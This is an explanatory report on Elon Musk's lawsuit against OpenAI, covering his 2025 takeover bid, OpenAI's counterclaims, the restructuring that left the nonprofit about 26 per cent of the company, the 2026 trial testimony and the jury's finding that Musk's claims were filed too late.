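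The most damaging evidence came from one of the bidders. Ron Baron, the founder of Baron Capital, told CNBC that he had committed only $5mn and had done very little work on the offer. According to OpenAI's account of the interview, he also suggested that the bid was meant to get "discovery" and see "behind the wall" at OpenAI. The filing is less persuasive when it traces the price to a joke about 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's novel *Look to Windward*, because Musk's $54.20-a-share price for Twitter was widely taken as a joke about cannabis and he went through with that offer. His approach to Zuckerberg is ambiguous, because it suggests both that he was looking for real money and that he did not yet have enough.

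Musk asked the court to dismiss or postpone the counterclaims. Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss them in August 2025 (The Star, *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*, 2025). California law shields statements made as part of litigation, and the letter had come from Musk's trial lawyer. But the judge found that promoting the bid in the media was separate enough from arguing in court to fall outside that protection (Mealey's, *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says*, 2025). OpenAI kept both claims, for unfair competition and for interfering with its business relationships. In the same ruling, she threw out Musk's racketeering claims (Swift, *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*, 2025).

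She had ruled only that OpenAI could pursue the counterclaims and had not decided whether the bid was a sham. Two weeks later, a magistrate judge ruled that further discovery into the offer and Meta's possible role would have to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

The counterclaims survived the dismissal of Musk's own claims in May 2026. MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026) reports that Musk answered them that August, responding to 127 allegations and accusing OpenAI of inequitable conduct of its own. A July order could also let his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft go forward, though *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) notes that the judge had been sceptical of them.

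### What the nonprofit received

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Altman told employees the company made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general, according to the Irish Examiner's *OpenAI reverses course and says its nonprofit will continue to control business*. He did not credit Musk. Altman's explanation is plausible because the attorneys general had the power to block the deal and Musk did not. But the FT's February story shows that within days of the bid the board was already looking at ways to preserve the nonprofit's power.

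The headline of the FT's article in The Irish Times, *OpenAI ditches plan to convert to for-profit business* (2025), makes the change sound bigger than it was. OpenAI still intended to turn the for-profit into a public benefit corporation, and the article reported that it was still negotiating how much of the new company Microsoft and the nonprofit would own. OpenAI was also under pressure to finish, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut its commitment by $10bn if the restructuring was not complete that year.

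OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. The nonprofit received about 26 per cent of the new corporation and Microsoft about 27 per cent, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The nonprofit also kept special voting rights, similar to those the FT had described in February, that let it appoint and remove the corporation's directors. OpenAI was worth $500bn at the time, which made the nonprofit's shares worth about $130bn.

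That is more than four times the $30bn OpenAI had discussed earlier, but much of the increase came from the rise in OpenAI's valuation. The nonprofit's percentage share better reflects what changed in the negotiations. The $30bn was about 12 per cent of OpenAI at the February 2025 valuation, or about 19 per cent if the figure dates from the previous funding round, which valued the company at $157bn. The nonprofit ended up with a larger share than either. The bid may have helped, although the attorneys general had their own reasons to push for more.

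Some critics thought it was still far too little. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250bn and possibly above $500bn. He argues that 26 per cent was a poor exchange because the old caps left most of OpenAI's future profits to the nonprofit. The loss is real, since the nonprofit would have collected everything above the caps if OpenAI became enormously profitable. But his figures depend on how likely that was, and on whether OpenAI could have become that profitable under a structure that its investors were threatening to stop funding.

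### Three prices for different things

At trial Musk sought up to $134bn, a figure close enough to the nonprofit's $130bn holding to invite confusion.

| Amount | Date | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| $97.4bn | February 2025 | An offer for all the nonprofit's assets, including control of OpenAI |
| About $130bn | October 2025 | The market value of the nonprofit's 26 per cent, without a price for its voting rights |
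| Up to $134bn | April and May 2026 | The gains that Musk's expert attributed to his contributions, including $25bn for Microsoft |

The bid was lower than the later value of the shares, even though it included control, mainly because OpenAI's valuation nearly doubled in between. The trial figure was a claim about how much of OpenAI's and Microsoft's gains was due to Musk.

His expert worked this out by crediting him with 50 to 75 per cent of the value of the nonprofit's stake. If the top percentage produced the top figure of $109bn for OpenAI, the expert must have valued the stake at about $145bn, which is close to the October value. The percentage was much harder to justify. Musk gave at most about a third of the money that OpenAI raised in donations, so even the low end of the range depended heavily on his other contributions, which the Financial Times described as his time and reputation.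 Neither has a market price, so the judge's complaint about "numbers out of the air", which the FT repeated before the verdict, was reasonable.

The method also didn't fit what Musk later asked for. The expert had measured OpenAI's gain by the value of shares the charity itself owned. That made some sense while Musk was claiming the money as an early backer, but in April 2026 he asked for it to go to the charity. He would then have needed to show what the charity had lost, such as its right to profits above the caps. A percentage of the shares it still held does not measure that loss.

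By the end of the trial, SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, had reported that Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180bn. The article did not break the figure down and mistakenly listed Microsoft as a plaintiff, so the FT's $134bn is the safer figure.

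## Sworn testimony, OpenAI's safety claims and the verdict

On 24 April 2026, four days before the trial opened, Judge Gonzalez Rogers let Musk drop his fraud claims, which left two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint, as Fortune (2026) reported. Over the next three weeks more than 20 witnesses testified, and much of their testimony concerned whether Musk or Altman was fit to control a powerful technology.

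### Musk's account

Musk testified first, over three days. He told the jury that the defendants wanted the case to look complicated, but it was "actually very simple. It is not OK to steal a charity." According to the Financial Times, he said he had thought of the idea and the name, recruited the key people and provided "all of the initial funding". The funding claim is doubtful, since Musk had put his own share at 70 per cent in 2017.

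He then connected the charity to safety. He said computers might be much smarter than humans as soon as next year, so it mattered who was in charge of AI and whether people trusted them. Putting someone untrustworthy in charge, he said, would be "dangerous to the whole world".

OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt began his cross-examination with Musk's funding of OpenAI. Musk had said he would contribute $1bn but had given about $38mn. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), Musk grew visibly irritated when Savitt suggested he had backed out of the commitment, and called some of the questions "unfair" and "misleading". Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits* reported that the judge told Savitt off for not letting Musk answer one question but rejected Musk's complaint that Savitt was leading him.

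Savitt also got Musk to agree that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X were all for-profit companies. Musk objected to the amount of profit. If OpenAI set the cap on investors' returns "super high", he said, it was "really a for-profit at that point" (Fortune, 2026). This position is coherent, but it weakened his case on timing, because if the 100-fold cap of 2019 was already too high, the breach was five years old when he sued.

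xAI was harder to explain, because Musk had made it a for-profit while maintaining that powerful AI belonged in a nonprofit. Under cross-examination on 30 April he faced questions about whether xAI had used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, to build Grok from OpenAI's models. He called it a general practice among AI companies and, when pressed on whether that meant yes, answered "Partly". He also lost a fight to keep xAI's own safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). None of this shows that OpenAI treated its donors honestly. It does show that Musk was not running his own lab by the rule he wanted the court to apply to OpenAI.

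### Altman's account

Altman testified on 12 May that Musk at one point asked for 90 per cent of OpenAI's equity, then lowered the figure but always insisted on a controlling stake, the Financial Times reported. Altman recalled that when the other founders asked Musk what would happen if he died, he said that "maybe control would pass to my children". Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* gives the quote as "maybe I should pass it to my children", which sounds more like a plan. Both versions are Altman's memory of a conversation about nine years earlier.

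The ownership tables from 2017 gave Musk 51 or 55 per cent, so the 90 per cent figure also depends on Altman's memory. Altman told the jury that Musk "was unwilling to commit in writing" to giving up long-term control. Musk had predicted in an email that his control would change quickly as the board grew, but the email did not commit him to this. Sutskever, who testified the day before Altman, gave a less alarming reason for Musk's demands, saying Musk felt his other businesses had suffered when he gave up some control.

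Altman also harshly criticized Musk as a manager. He said Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to rank the researchers by their accomplishments so that they could "take a chainsaw through" the list, and that Musk's departure was "a morale boost in some ways". Other witnesses told the jury that Musk had a hot temper and lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026).

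Musk's lawyer Steven Molo focused on Altman's honesty. Asked if he always told the truth, Altman said he believed he was truthful but was sure there had been "some time in my life when I have not". In an exchange printed by The Ringer (2026), Altman did not want to repeat exactly what Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had said about him. Molo's side asked whether the essence was that he was dishonest, and Altman replied, "OK." He also revealed that he had been considering a run for governor of California in 2017, which helps explain why Sutskever and Brockman asked him about his political goals that September.

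### The removal of Altman in 2023

When OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman in November 2023, it said he had been "not consistently candid". The firing was unrelated to Musk's donations, but Musk's lawyers presented it as evidence that OpenAI's executives were dishonest and no longer served the charity's mission, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

Murati, who briefly replaced Altman as chief executive, testified by recorded video. She said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", and that he had sometimes deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever, a former board member, said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for the directors (RTÉ). Two other former directors, Helen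 Toner and Tasha McCauley, also testified about the firing (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Directors and executives also complained that Altman resisted the board's oversight (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). Altman told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board".

Sutskever is the most useful of these witnesses because he was not on anyone's side. He valued his stake in OpenAI at $7bn, so he stood to lose a great deal if Musk won, yet he gave Musk's lawyers some of their best evidence against Altman. He also helped OpenAI, having changed his mind in 2023 and supported Altman's return, and he told the jury that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", as ABC7 News quoted him. Microsoft's chief executive was dismissive of the firing, as the Financial Times reported in *Satya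 Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was "amateur city"*. The board could still have had good reasons for a badly organised firing.

This was the closest the trial came to addressing OpenAI's safety arrangements. OpenAI had long presented nonprofit control as a safeguard because directors with no duty to enrich shareholders could stop the company from doing something dangerous, but only if the chief executive told them what was going on. If Murati and Sutskever were right, the safeguard was working badly in 2023, whether or not any of OpenAI's models was dangerous.

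### What the jury heard about safety

OpenAI responded to Musk's warnings by arguing that he had not put safety first when he had the chance. Its main witness on this was Joshua Achiam, now its chief futurist. At an all-staff meeting on the day Musk left in 2018, Achiam questioned him about "reckless" proposals that could imperil AI safety, and Musk called him a "jackass". Colleagues including Dario Amodei, who now runs the rival lab Anthropic, later gave Achiam a gold trophy shaped like the back half of a donkey, inscribed "never stop being a jackass for safety". The Financial Times, which described the trophy in its report on the closing arguments, did not explain what Musk had proposed.

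Achiam works for OpenAI, so he had an obvious reason to remember the argument in the company's favour. The trophy is better evidence, because his colleagues had it made long before the lawsuit. It suggests that people at OpenAI saw the argument as being about safety, but outsiders can't tell whether the proposals were reckless without knowing the details.

Musk's side called Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has written widely about the risks of advanced AI. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* lists him among the witnesses heard by the start of the third week. When Molo asked what Russell could discuss, the judge replied that existential risk, including human extinction, was outside the scope of the trial. She also cut Musk off when he raised the subject. Her limit was reasonable, because the probability of extinction has no bearing on whether a donor's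 gifts created a trust or whether he sued in time. But it meant that the jury heard very little evidence about safety, even though the subject came up often.

Testing OpenAI's safety claims would have required evidence of how it evaluated particular models, what it found and whether it ever delayed a release as a result. The FT's reports on Musk's and Altman's testimony, the closing arguments and the verdict mention no such evidence, nor do they mention Russell. Readers will learn almost nothing from the case about whether OpenAI's models are safe.

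### Who stood to gain

The trial produced much better evidence about money. Brockman testified that he had invested none of his own money to get his $30bn stake in OpenAI, according to Newsday (2026). Molo asked why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit, Bloomberg Law reported. Brockman also disclosed financial ties to Altman that had not been public (Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026)).

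Altman's conflicts came from his stakes, worth more than $2bn, in companies that did business with OpenAI, including Reddit, the nuclear energy start-up Helion and the chipmaker Cerebras. The Republican-led House oversight committee opened an investigation into these holdings in the week of the closing arguments. Molo called Altman "a CEO who was involved in transactions which are admittedly conflicted" and told jurors that if they did not believe him, OpenAI could not win. That last claim was legally wrong, as the verdict soon showed, because OpenAI could win on the deadline alone.

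Stakes of this size give executives a reason to release products quickly and play down the risks, but they aren't evidence that anyone did so. Musk had a similar incentive, since he had merged xAI into SpaceX, which was preparing for a stock-market listing, and he also had a grudge. The Ringer recounts reports that he approached OpenAI's founders about a settlement two days before the trial and, when Brockman rebuffed him, wrote that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America".

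### Which deadline applied

The jury applied shorter filing deadlines than the four years the FT reported. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* listed the filing periods in the judge's instructions and the resulting cutoff dates. A claim was too late if Musk knew or should have known about it before its cutoff date.

| Claim | Against | Limit | Date sued | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | 3 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
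| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | 2 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting the breach of trust | Microsoft | 3 years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

FindLaw gives the same two periods for the claims against OpenAI, while The Ringer has them the wrong way round.

In September 2020 Musk tweeted that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI, and Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen repeatedly returned to the tweet. Musk had three years to sue OpenAI, so the tweet was evidence that he had understood the problem eleven months before the cutoff. A four-year limit would have put the tweet after the cutoff.

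Musk's lawyers replied that Altman and Brockman had "intentionally concealed their fraudulent conduct", the Financial Times reported. They said Musk discovered this only in 2022, when reports emerged that Microsoft was planning a major investment, and he texted Altman that the deal "feels like a bait and switch". Musk testified that he had worked it out from the size of the investment, reasoning that Microsoft would not have invested $10bn without expecting a large return. He also described three phases of growing suspicion, the last beginning around 2022.

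Molo's second argument did not depend on concealment. Microsoft had made deals with OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and Musk said the first two had not troubled him. Molo called the 2023 deal a "horse of a different color" because it gave Microsoft valuable rights to OpenAI's technology and a greater share of its profits. If the breach happened in 2023, Musk had sued in time regardless of what he knew earlier. But this made the concealment argument look unnecessary, since there would have been nothing to conceal before 2023. Local News Matters observed a similar difficulty for the defendants, who argued both that Musk had known about his claims for years and that he had never had any.

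The defence's best document was Altman's August 2018 term sheet for the for-profit. When Savitt pressed Musk on whether he had read it, Musk said he had not read the fine print (*Musk Didn't Read 'Fine Print' on OpenAI For-Profit Pivot*, 2026). This was a weak answer because the test included what he should have known, and his own family office had recognised the document as a for-profit plan at the time.

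Savitt told the jury such deadlines exist because evidence disappears and people forget. By his count, witnesses had said between 150 and 200 times that they did not remember something, nearly all of them on Musk's side.

### The verdict

The nine jurors began deliberating on Monday 18 May and finished in about two hours. Both sides had agreed to a verdict form that began with the filing deadline. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* explains that the jurors unanimously answered yes to Question 1, whether the statute of limitations barred the trust claim, and to Question 3, which asked the same about unjust enrichment. Following the form's instructions, they skipped the other six questions.

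The jury was advisory, so the decision was legally the judge's. She immediately adopted the jury's finding, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". She then dismissed both claims as untimely, and the claim against Microsoft failed as a result.

The jury never reached the question of whether OpenAI and its leaders breached Musk's charitable trust. The FT reported this correctly, but some summaries overstated the verdict. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026), for example, says the jury found that they "did not breach" the trust.

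Nobody decided whether Musk's donations had created a trust. The judge had instructed the jurors that a gift to a charity can create one if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. She contrasted a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease with a gift to the hospital itself. Musk said he had given for the specific purpose of developing safe, open-source AI for the benefit of humanity. That was nearly OpenAI's entire mission, so his donations look more like the general gift to the hospital, and he might well have lost on this point even if he had sued in 2019.

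The jury also did not decide whether the 2023 Microsoft deal and the executives' equity would have breached a trust. OpenAI argued that its nonprofit was now worth about $200bn. That is strong evidence that nobody had stripped the charity of its assets, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had kept to the purpose of the gifts, since a rich foundation can own a company that neither shares its technology nor puts safety first. The jurors also did not consider two further defences, that Musk's delay had unfairly harmed OpenAI and that his own misconduct should disqualify him.

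The case never reached the question of remedies, so Stavros Gadinis's prediction about them went untested. He thought Musk had done "a good job of tarnishing Altman" but that it was hard to come out of the case with a worse reputation than Musk. Jill Horwitz called the outcome a "technical decision" and expected "ongoing scrutiny" of whether OpenAI was meeting its nonprofit obligations. The attorneys general, who do not have to show that they donated anything, are now mainly responsible for that scrutiny.

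### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk announced the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He wrote that the judge and jury had ruled only on a "calendar technicality", and that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity (The Decoder (2026)). In another post, later deleted, he called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

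The judge suggested that Musk would struggle on appeal because when he learned of his claims is a question of fact, Fortune reported. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. The jury was advisory, and its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, the Northwestern law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law in *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), so the appeal would have to challenge the judge's own finding. Musk would probably do better to argue that the judge gave the jury the wrong limitation periods or misstated the law on concealment, since appeals judges decide legal questions afresh.

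Musk may also have to wait to appeal, because a losing party in federal court can normally do so only after the judge has dealt with every claim, unless she enters judgment early on part of the case. In August 2026, OpenAI's counterclaims and Musk's antitrust claims were still open. The trial did not help him with the antitrust claims. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* that Gonzalez Rogers said one lesson of the trial was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry".

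By then, a separate Musk appeal against OpenAI had reached the Ninth Circuit. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports that xAI accuses OpenAI of poaching its engineers to obtain trade secrets, a dispute unrelated to the charity.
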